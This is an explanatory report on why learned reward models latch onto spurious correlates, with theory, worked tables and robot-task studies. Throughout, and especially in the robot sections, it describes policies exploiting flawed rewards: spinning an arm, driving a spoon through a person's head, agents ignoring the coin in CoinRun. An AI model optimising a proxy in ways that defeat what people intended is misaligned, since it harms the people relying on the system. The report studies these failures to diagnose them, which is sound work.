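# How the choice of inputs leads learned reward models to rely on spurious correlates

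## What does a reward model see, and what is a spurious correlate?

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that scores a robot's behaviour or a language model's response. Developers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. They collect people's judgements of examples, fit a neural network to those judgements, and train the robot or language model to get high scores from the network. A spurious correlate is a property that tends to appear with what people want in the training examples but is not the reason they want it. A reward model that relies on one can do well on test data and still teach the robot or language model the wrong behaviour.

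*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison in the training data shows a large red box and a small blue box, and the person always prefers the large one. A network whose score depends on redness fits these comparisons as well as a network whose score depends on size. The network that relies on redness makes no error until it is given a large blue box and a small red one, and then it scores the small box higher.

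### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to behaviour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this kind of training up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, then marked which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A plain choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so it cannot include the reason for the choice. Hwang and colleagues want people to add that reason in words.

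The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(A) is the reward of behaviour A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. For a clip, r(A) is the sum of the rewards at each time step. Training adjusts the learned reward r̂ to minimise

loss = −average of log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)).

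This amounts to logistic regression on score differences. With a gap of 0, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, and with a gap of 2, the higher-scored option has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, the raw score is not an absolute measure of how good something is.

The system that the score shapes is the policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action or a prompt to a response. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step so that its expected score rises. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

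average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the model before this stage of training, and KL a measure of how far the two have drifted apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The worry behind it is distribution shift, a difference between the data that trained a model and the cases it meets later. Optimisation creates such a shift by itself, because a policy that seeks high scores will produce behaviour that nobody compared during training.

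This report also refers often to two related methods. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, although several different reward functions may explain them equally well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as an implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss.

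### Four forms of input

The features a reward model can rely on depend on its input representation, the form in which it receives a behaviour or response. One such form is a list of state variables, which are measured quantities. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies a simulated reaching task in which the list holds joint angles, angular velocities, and the offset between the arm's tip and its target. Someone has to choose which quantities to include, and can leave some out.

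Designers can't choose a reward model's inputs as easily when it takes pixels, because an image includes colour, background and lighting along with the objects. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward model four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels. They blacked out the score because it would have revealed the reward.

A language reward model receives a prompt and a response as text, which includes the response's length, layout and tone as well as its content. In practice, the model computes its score from a pretrained network's features of that text, so those features are also an input. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common construction, which takes a language model already fine-tuned on good responses and adds one linear layer that turns its final internal features into a single number. The new layer starts with whatever distinctions pretraining has built into those features,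 useful or not, though further training can also change the underlying network.

### Causal features, spurious correlates and redundant inputs

A causal feature is a property that people's preference depends on, so changing it alone changes the preference. A spurious correlate predicts the preference in the training data but does not determine it. Researchers also call it a shortcut, proxy, nuisance variable or distractor. Tien and colleagues write that one can arise because the correlate and the causal feature have a common cause, or because the data collection favoured certain combinations, as it did with the boxes.

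*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an assumption called invariance, which holds that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the causal ones are held fixed. But the paper also allows that a spurious feature may influence annotators, and calls it spurious because it should not determine the policy's behaviour at test time. These two statements are in tension. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers, then length is a cause of the labels, and the labels alone can't show that it is spurious. The definition works only once somebody has decided which preferences the system ought to serve, which is easy for boxes but often contestable for text.

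A feature can also be causal in one context and irrelevant in another. Colour matters to a person who is sorting boxes by colour but not to one who wants to store toys. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that a summary should be more concise than creative writing, so cuts that improve a summary can make a story worse. A fixed list of causal features will therefore be wrong for some tasks.

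Inputs are redundant when they carry much the same information in the training data, so that several of them can explain the same labels. Suppose a reward model scores a box by adding a size weight if it is large and a red weight if it is red. In every training pair, the preferred box is large and red and the other is small and blue, so the score gap is the sum of the two weights, and the loss depends only on that sum. If the colours are swapped, the large box's score minus the small red box's is the size weight minus the red weight.

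| Weight on size | Weight on red | Predicted preference for the large box, training colours | Predicted preference for the large box, swapped colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The training comparisons cannot separate these three reward models, and neither could a million more of the same kind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, in general, every combination of the relevant properties must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two properties are perfectly correlated, no method can disentangle their effects from the comparisons alone. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the exceptions can separate the effects, but collecting enough of them takes a lot of data.

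### Wrong reward, wrong goal, wrong cue

Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. The fault lies in the reward, and the policy may be maximising it very well.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the policy still learns the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded them only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022),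 in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. One of their agents got stuck when they flipped its view upside down, so they do not count that failure as goal misgeneralisation.

Policies face the same ambiguity between cues as reward models do, and the cue they follow varies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually carried over more strongly than colour in twelve agents, each trained on a different combination of the two. Their result is better evidence of a general tendency because they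 tested 276 pairings of objects, while the 89% comes from one.

A wrong reward and a wrong goal need different fixes. Improving the reward model would not have helped the CoinRun agents, whose reward was already right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a related distinction between goal misgeneralisation and goal misspecification, where the training objective itself fails to capture what people want. A misidentified reward is a misspecified objective that was learned in training rather than written by a designer. Both failures can also occur together, when a policy learns the wrong goal from a reward that was already wrong.

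The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where no reward is involved. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on with the brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. That rule matches the recordings closely but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked.

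De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's past path as an extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this problem as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. According to the paper, each known instance has its own fix, and there is no evidence that any of these fixes transfers to another instance.

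### Tests that expose a misidentified reward

The standard check on a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred item gets the higher score. Held-out pairs normally come from the same collection as the training pairs. If every training pair includes a large red box, every held-out pair does too, and all three reward models in the table get 100% accuracy.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built sets of text comparisons in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, and labelled the pairs with a reward that depended on both. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Testing only on pairs like the training data would have missed most of this decline. Both properties were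 causal, so correlated features can harm a reward model even when neither is spurious, presumably because the model misjudges how much each property counts.

Accuracy can also mislead because it is measured on the wrong cases. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the current policy produces, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these outputs may differ substantially from the pairs in a benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

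A swap test deliberately reverses a correlation in the training data. Hwang and colleagues ran one in simulation on a picking task with two cubes, where the larger cube was always red in the training data. A reward model trained on state variables with the plain Bradley–Terry loss ranked 98.0% of ordinary held-out pairs correctly, but only 54.0% when the colours were exchanged. For a model trained on images, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. A model that had merely lost track of size would be right about 50% of the time, so 16.7% means that the image model's score mostly follows colour. The 54.0% is harder to interpret because it is an average over three training runs, and it could reflect a mixture of cues in each run or different cues in different runs. A swap test gives a clear answer only about the correlate it reverses.

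The other test, which doesn't require a list of suspected correlates, is to train a policy on the learned reward and then score that policy by the true reward. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, a reward model with 96.6% test accuracy produced a policy that succeeded in 10% of trials, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. A poor result could also mean that reinforcement learning had failed to find the behaviour that the learned reward scores highest, so they compared the two policies' scores under the learned reward. The less successful policy scored higher, which indicates that the learned reward was at fault.

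This test requires a true reward, which is rarely available outside simulation, but human judges can take its place. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised policies against a reward model to varying degrees and had labellers compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse with further optimisation.

Which policy the researchers score also matters. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, and found that this prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A policy trained alongside its reward model can therefore look fine even though the finished reward function is flawed. McKinney, Duan and colleagues showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can fail when reused to train new policies from random starting points.

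## Why would a reward model rely on a correlate when the real cause is in its input?

In the box example, size and colour matched in every comparison, so no amount of data could have shown which one mattered. In most training data the correlation is weaker, as if some of the large boxes were blue. A reward model that receives the size of every box could then learn to rely on size. Whether it does depends on how accurately the model measures the causal feature, how people produce the labels, and how training selects among solutions that fit almost equally well. Correlation between the inputs isn't enough by itself to make the model rely on the wrong one, but it makes problems from any of these three sources worse.

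### Two ways a correlate can gain weight

Moya and colleagues analyse models whose score is a weighted sum of features. Their derivation is for DPO, where training minimises the average of −log σ(β θ·Δφ). Here Δφ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, θ is the change in the weights from the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. A linear reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss is the special case where β is 1 and the weights start from zero.

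When score differences are small, two averages over the training pairs determine where training ends:

μ = average of Δφ, and Σ = average of Δφ Δφᵀ.

The vector μ records how preferred responses differ from rejected ones on average. The matrix Σ records how much the features vary between the two responses and how far they vary together. At the start, the model gives each response a 50% chance, and the gradient pushes the weights in the direction of μ. If preferred answers are longer on average, the very first step raises the weight on length, whether or not length matters to anyone. As the weights grow, the model predicts more of the preferences and the push weakens. To first order, the gradient is −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ, so training comes to rest where

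Σθ = (2/β) μ.

The simplest case has one causal feature and one spurious one, scaled so that each difference has a mean square of 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. Solving the two equations gives

causal weight = (2/β) · (μc − ρμs) / (1 − ρ²)

spurious weight = (2/β) · (μs − ρμc) / (1 − ρ²),

where μc and μs are the average differences in the causal and the spurious feature.

The spurious weight has two terms. The μs term, which the paper calls "mean spurious bias", appears whenever preferred responses have more of the correlate on average. The −ρμc term, which it calls "correlation leakage", appears whenever the two features overlap. The main theorem is that if either μs or ρ is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, even with unlimited data. "Generically" means that exceptions exist, but values picked at random have zero probability of producing one.

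When μc and ρ are both positive, the "leakage" term lowers the spurious weight, although its name suggests that the correlate gets some of the cause's credit. Suppose preferred answers are more accurate and accurate answers tend to be longer, but preferred answers are not longer than rejected ones on average. Then people must have chosen the shorter answer when accuracy was equal, and the model correctly learns a negative weight on length.

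### The error that more data cannot remove

The second result concerns deployment, where the correlate may stop tracking the cause. Let J(θ) be the average log-likelihood that a model with weights θ gives to preferences at deployment. Three sets of weights matter: θ_best, which does best at deployment; θ_train, which unlimited training data would produce; and θ_n, which the model learned from n comparisons. The shortfall splits into two parts:

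J(θ_best) − J(θ_n) = [J(θ_best) − J(θ_train)] + [J(θ_train) − J(θ_n)].

The second bracket is estimation error, and the part of it due to sampling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The first bracket is shift error, and n does not appear in it. If the causal differences stay the same and only the average of the correlate changes, the objective changes by about

(β/2) · spurious weight · (μs at deployment − μs in training).

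A spurious weight therefore does no harm while the correlate's statistics match those in training. If the correlation reverses, the correlate reduces the average score gap by as much as it used to increase it. If the correlation disappears, the correlate adds nothing to the gap on average, but it still varies between responses and adds noise to the ranking.

This split is an identity, so it holds for any model. It shows that more data of the same kind don't change the shift error, but it doesn't show that there is any. Whether there is shift error depends on whether the spurious weight is still nonzero with unlimited data.

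### When the two terms cancel

The spurious weight is zero when μs = ρμc. This looks like a coincidence, but an ordinary labelling process produces it.

Suppose β = 1 and a labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, looking only at the causal feature and giving it a weight w. If two responses differ by c in that feature, the labeller picks the first with a probability of about 1/2 + wc/4 when wc is small. On average over many pairs, preferred responses exceed rejected ones by w/2 in the causal feature and by ρw/2 in the correlate. So μs = ρμc, the spurious weight is zero, and the causal weight is w. Preferred responses contain more of the correlate only because it accompanies the cause, and the leakage term subtracts exactly that amount. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and μc = 0.10, μs is 0.09 and the numerator of the spurious weight is 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.

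This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose proof allows for exact cancellation but dismisses it as a case of measure zero. Treating it as negligible assumes that μ and Σ can vary independently, but in preference data the labelling rule fixes μ once Σ is given. Exact cancellation occurs when the labeller is accurate and the model sees everything the labeller sees. It doesn't depend on small score differences, because logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the true choice probabilities whenever the model can represent them and no input is an exact combination of the others. The same weights are then best in training and at deployment, and the shift error is also zero. Redundant inputs alone are therefore not enough to produce a spurious weight that persists with unlimited data.

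The researchers make a stronger claim in a LessWrong post about the paper, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*: under the paper's assumptions, ordinary training will put weight on how good a response looks even with infinite preference data that perfectly match how good it is. The calculation above shows that this requires a further condition, which labels that never err can partly provide. With such labels, larger weights always fit better, so training stops only because of a penalty, a cap on the weights or a fixed number of steps, and any of these can leave some weight on the correlate.

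### What sustains the correlate in the experiments

Moya and colleagues do find spurious weights in their simulations, so something in the data must break the condition. In most cases, their appendices show what breaks it.

In the basic linear dataset, the simulated labeller's choice depends on the full feature difference, including the spurious part, so a model that fits the labels well should give the correlate weight. Another version has no labeller and draws the differences between winners and losers from a normal distribution with an arbitrary mean and covariance, so μs need not equal ρμc.

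A third version meets the condition, with a labeller that uses only the causal features. There the spurious weights rise, overshoot and then drift downwards, and after 15,000 training steps they are still above the value that the formula predicts. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences that have grown too large for the small-margin approximation. An unfinished training run would look much the same. In the two-feature case, gradient descent from zero gives a spurious weight of

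(w/2) · (e^(−(1−ρ)t) − e^(−(1+ρ)t)), where t = steps × learning rate × β²/4.

The spurious weight starts at zero, rises and returns to zero. With the paper's learning rate of 0.005 and β of 0.5, and with ρ set at 0.75 for illustration, it peaks at 31% of w after about 4,000 steps and is still 15% of w after 15,000. The model quickly learns that the two features together predict the label, but only slowly learns which one the label depends on, because the pairs in which they disagree are few and their differences small. Stopping early can therefore leave a spurious weight that further training would have removed.

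The deployment experiment is harder to explain, because the settings listed in the paper do not account for its result. Its labels also depend only on causal features, which have a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones, and its training sets contain up to 50,000 pairs. Yet when the researchers reverse the sign of the spurious features, accuracy levels off just below 50%. The training procedure applies a tiny penalty to the weights and caps their overall size, and a cap can leave weight on the spurious features. But if all the features have equal variance, the causal weights would still be larger and accuracy would stay above 50%.

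The reason for relying on a correlate is clearer in the neural-network experiment. Each simulated response has a hidden quality, and the labels follow it. The network receives a scrambled mixture of ten causal features, each equal to the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and several spurious features. One spurious feature is a shortcut that multiplies the quality by six and adds noise of only 0.15, so it measures quality far more precisely than the causal features do. A network trained to minimize error should use the shortcut, and this one did. Its accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to the post.

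In a language-model task about choosing hotels, the spurious fields, such as lobby size and number of employees, are deterministic functions of each hotel's overall utility. One such field is nearly enough to determine the answer, whereas using the causal fields requires combining price, distance, star rating and the amenities that suit the particular guest. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the task, which adds a fixed random amount to each hotel's utility. If the description doesn't reveal that amount, the spurious fields, which correlate with utility, may carry information that no causal field contains.

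The last case is a small reward-learning example in which two options that differ in one causal feature always differ in the correlate too, and vice versa. The two are perfectly correlated, as with the boxes. All of these experiments show a spurious weight, but it persists for different reasons in each, so the fixes would also differ.

### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from any of the papers. The true reward equals x, and s is a correlate of x. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. We fit the reward model to ratings by least squares with unlimited data. Fitting it to comparisons would take longer arithmetic but give weights in the same proportions when score differences are small. The last two columns show the share of pairs that the fitted model ranks correctly, first with the training correlation and then with its sign reversed, assuming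 the features are normally distributed.

| What the model receives | Weight on x | Weight on correlate | Correct, training correlation | Correct, reversed correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean x, and s | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| x with noise of variance 0.5, and s | 0.28 | 0.65 | 88% | 27% |
| Clean x, and s, with a ridge penalty of 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 94% | 81% |
| Clean x, and an exact copy of x in units three times as large | 0.10 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |

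With clean inputs, the correlate gets no weight, even though its correlation with the truth is 0.9, because it adds no information once x is known.

Noise changes this, because s now contains information about the true x that the noisy reading lacks. If the noise has variance v, the weights are

weight on x = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + v), and weight on s = ρv / (1 − ρ² + v).

The best available predictor of the reward puts more than twice as much weight on s as on x. A model that received only the noisy x would rank about 80% of pairs correctly both before and after the correlation reverses. Adding s raises that to 88% on data like the training data but lowers it to 27%, well below chance, after the reversal. Choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would therefore select the one that fails after the reversal.

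The formula also shows that the more closely a correlate follows the cause, the less noise in the causal input is needed for the model to rely mainly on the correlate. When the two have a correlation of 0.9, the noise must have a variance of about 0.23 before reversing that correlation makes the predictions negatively correlated with the truth. At a correlation of 0.99, a variance of about 0.02 is enough.

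In the third row x is clean again, but a ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, simulates the effect of scarce data. This penalty is smaller when the model spreads a prediction over two similar inputs than when it relies on only one. The harm is milder, since x keeps the larger weight and the model still ranks most pairs correctly after the reversal.

The result in the last row depends only on units. Any weights fit perfectly if the weight on x plus three times the weight on the copy equals 1. Gradient descent from zero moves each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so the copy's weight grows three times as fast. Because the copy is also three times as large as x, it contributes nine times as much to the prediction, or 90% of the total. If the copy later reverses its sign, the model ranks every pair wrongly. Nine copies in the original units would have the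 same effect, so recording the correlate in many places in the input increases the model's reliance on it, even if nobody intended that.

### Regularisation and tuning

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that the ridge effect is general. They study linear regression in which the labels depend only on a core feature, such as the boat in a picture, but a spurious feature, such as the blue water behind it, is correlated with the core feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they keep the water, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and calculate how much the model's output still varies with the original label.

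This quantity averages to zero over the label noise when there is no penalty and enough data for a unique solution, which agrees with the first row of the table. With a penalty, it is generally nonzero, and its size depends on how closely the spurious feature follows the core one and on how "simple" the spurious feature is. The paper relates simplicity to the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance, which is roughly the variance along its strongest direction. A feature whose variation is concentrated in one strong direction can change the prediction with a small weight, so the penalty barely limits its effect.

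Scarce data strengthen the penalty. In the paper's formula, a small ridge penalty acts about twice as strongly as its nominal value when there are only twice as many examples as inputs. Over-parameterisation, or having many more parameters than needed, has a related effect. Bombari and Mondelli study a model that passes its inputs through a wide layer of fixed random weights and then fits a linear output. They show that this model behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty that depends on how over-parameterised the model is.

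Tuning the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the value that minimises error on data like the training data lies in a range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Some of that reliance improves accuracy on ordinary test data, so a developer who tunes a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same collection will tend to accept it.

### Which causes disappear with more data

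In any finite dataset, the correlate will by chance explain a little of what the cause leaves unexplained, so its fitted weight will be somewhat above or below zero. This sampling error shrinks toward zero with more comparisons of the same kind, but correlated inputs require more of them. If the correlation is ρ, estimating the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much data, which is about 5 times as much at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as much at 0.99.

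More data also weaken the effect of regularisation if developers hold the penalty's total strength fixed or retune it as the dataset grows, because the data eventually outweigh the penalty. If they instead fix its strength per example, the penalty leaves the same spurious weight however many comparisons they collect. For the same reason, the deployment bound of Moya and colleagues contains a penalty term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

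More data does not fix the problem when the causal input is noisy. A million comparisons with a noisy x give a very precise estimate of the weights 0.28 on x and 0.65 on s. A better sensor would help, as would several readings of x for each example. A missing causal input is the extreme case of a noisy one. As the noise variance v in the formula grows without limit, the weight on x falls to zero and the weight on s rises to 0.9.

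A wrong functional form can have the same effect even when x is present and exact. Suppose people want a robot to move at a certain speed, and the reward falls with the square of the deviation from that speed. A reward model that can only multiply the deviation by a weight can't use it to predict the reward, because going too fast and going too slow are equally bad and their effects on the weight cancel out. If another input tracks the squared deviation, the model will rely entirely on that input. A more flexible model could compute the square, but it would have to learn to do so while an easier input was available.

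Bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer answers, also persists with any amount of data, because the reward model is reproducing the labels accurately. A commenter on the researchers' post describes a case in which labels follow what looks good at a glance, which has a correlation of 0.8 with what is good. Even if true quality is added to the input, the model puts nearly all its weight on looking good, because that best predicts the labels.

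More data also doesn't solve the problem of perfect correlation if the new pairs repeat the old pattern. Pairs that break the pattern would help, both here and when the causal input is noisy. In the noisy case, if s and x were uncorrelated in training, s would get no weight and the noisy x would get a weight of 0.67. Pairs that break the pattern would not help if the labeller really does reward the correlate.

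### Networks' preference for easy features

The models so far have been linear. With clean inputs and enough training, a linear model gives the correlate no weight. Neural networks have a further tendency that the two-channel theorem doesn't cover. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability).

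They built datasets from a core feature and a shortcut feature, and spread both over 100 input numbers. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut alone gave it at most that often. They then made the shortcut more available by amplifying it. Since both features carried information, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured bias as how much more a model relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier would, on a scale from −1 to 1.

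When the two features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and in one such case the bias reached 0.53. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce the bias. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones.

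The linear model in the last row of the table kept relying heavily on the larger copy because the copy was exact, so nothing in the data could correct the initial bias. But in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, the two features often disagreed, and those examples moved the linear models back towards the best weights. The nonlinear networks kept much of their bias despite the same examples. Most reward models are nonlinear networks, so a few comparisons in which the correlate and the cause disagree may correct them less than the linear theory predicts.

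Hermann and colleagues base their explanation on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the training of a very wide network as regression with a fixed set of patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. For two-layer networks, and with some further approximations, they prove that availability biases a network with the common ReLU activation but not a linear one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the idea to realistic datasets by measuring availability as the alignment between a label and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Researchers can calculate this alignment for a suspected shortcut as a measure of how quickly a network learns it.

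Availability also depends on how a feature appears in the input. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and made the circle larger. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. They suggest that this may be why image classifiers often use the background instead of the smaller object in the foreground. A reward model trained on comparisons is also a classifier, applied to the difference between two scores. But their networks were trained from scratch, and the result is harder to extend to reward models built on pretrained networks. Pretraining has already determined which features are easy to extract, and a feature's size in the image may no longer be the best guide to how easy it is to extract.

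## What happens in robot tasks when irrelevant inputs are added or relevant ones are missing?

Researchers can test these explanations directly in simulated robot tasks, because they write the true reward themselves and decide which quantities the reward model receives. Tien and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of this kind. They presented an early version at a workshop in July 2022 as *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, and the finished paper at ICLR in 2023. They varied the inputs, the labels and the network, and judged each learned reward by the policy it produced.

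### Tasks, comparisons and results

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In feeding, a robot arm carries a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In scratching, the robot has to find an itch on a person's arm and scratch it.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing some share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They labeled every comparison using the true reward instead of human judgments, so the labels contained no mistakes except those added deliberately for an experiment. They compared all pairs among 40, 120 and 324 recordings, which gave datasets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. Each recording in the largest dataset appears in 323 comparisons, so the data is much less varied than 52,326 comparisons of separate recordings would be.

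The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It took the state variables and the robot's action at each time step as input. The researchers added variables to the simulators' standard observations so that the inputs contained everything the true reward depends on. The results below are for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
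| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the failures came from the reward. More comparisons raised success in feeding from 6% to 44% to 60% across the three datasets. In reaching, success rose only from 4% to 10%, while the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In scratching, success never got much above 1%.

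An appendix reports a contrasting result for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the inputs. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33% of trials, compared with 86% for a better policy. But the learned reward was 816 for the better policy and 191 for the policy trained on it, so the reward was roughly right and reinforcement learning had failed to optimise it. The reward itself was clearly wrong only when it was learned from 780 comparisons.

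### What the learned rewards paid for

The reaching policy folds its arm and spins as fast as it can. The learned reward correctly ranks a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also rises slightly with angular velocity. This did little harm in the recordings, but once a policy could control its own speed, spinning faster became the largest source of reward available.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that at each time step the model adds 0.01 for each unit of angular velocity and at most 1 for a perfect reach. If speeds in the recordings stay below 10, velocity adds less than 0.1 and seldom reverses a comparison. But a policy that spins at 200 gets 2 per step, twice the most it could get by reaching. The effect of a spurious weight therefore depends on how far the policy can push the input, which test accuracy does not measure.

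In the feeding task, the robot moves the spoon into the person's head and past the back of it. Let d be the spoon's position along the line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. Along this line, the true reward's distance penalty is −|d|. In all the successful recordings, the spoon approaches from the front, where −|d| equals −d, so the comparisons fit either formula. The two formulas differ only behind the mouth. At d = −0.2, the true term is −0.2, while the learned term, −d, is +0.2 and keeps growing as the spoon moves further back.

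A small network can easily compute an absolute value, so its capacity was not the obstacle. The data did not require the line to bend at zero. As with the perfectly correlated red and blue boxes, two candidates fit the data equally well, but here both are functions of the same input.

The scratching policy keeps the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in a circle. Its learned reward gives too much weight to two action components, which correspond to two of the arm's joints.

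### Removing irrelevant inputs

The reaching model receives 13 numbers. The true reward depends on only five of them: three for the offset between the tip and the target, and two for the joint torques, which it penalises. The other eight are the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the angular velocities. Many of these are also redundant, because the joint angles and the target's position together determine the offset.

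Removing all eight irrelevant inputs made the policy much better. When Tien and colleagues removed them a few at a time, performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose a little without them, so the comparisons did contain some evidence against these inputs. That fits the previous section's account of slow correction, since training combined a small penalty on the weights with early stopping.

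Removing the irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task. These inputs included the spoon's orientation, the joint angles and the position of the head, but the main error involves the signed distance to the mouth, d, a causal input that stays in the model and is used in the wrong form. Supplying |d| directly, or adding recordings in which the spoon goes behind the head, would address the ambiguity about whether the reward depends on d or |d|.

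Results from Lunar Lander, a fourth task, in which a spacecraft has to land, support the same conclusion. Only one of the task's inputs, angular velocity, is irrelevant to the true reward, yet at all three dataset sizes the learned reward gave the policy trained with it a higher score than a far better policy.

### Hiding a relevant input

The feeding simulator's standard observations contain no information about the food. The researchers had added variables for how many pieces of food were in the mouth, how many were on the floor and how many had hit the person, along with others such as the force on the person. When they removed these variables, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

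(The 97% doesn't match the 60% in the table above, and the paper does not explain the difference. A larger reward network may account for it, since feeding with the largest dataset was the one setting in which bigger networks steadily helped.)

Without the food variables, the model could fit preferences about food only through the remaining inputs. It put more weight on one causal input, a component of the distance to the mouth, and on three non-causal inputs, a joint angle and two action components. The noisy-input calculation predicts this behaviour when the noise grows without limit.

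A policy trained on the true reward learned to feed properly from the same limited observations. The robot could therefore behave well without information about the food, though the reward model needed that information to learn people's preferences. Tien and colleagues conclude that a good reward must also exist on the limited inputs. For example, it could reward the robot for taking whatever action the successful policy would take. Training on the comparisons did not find such a reward.

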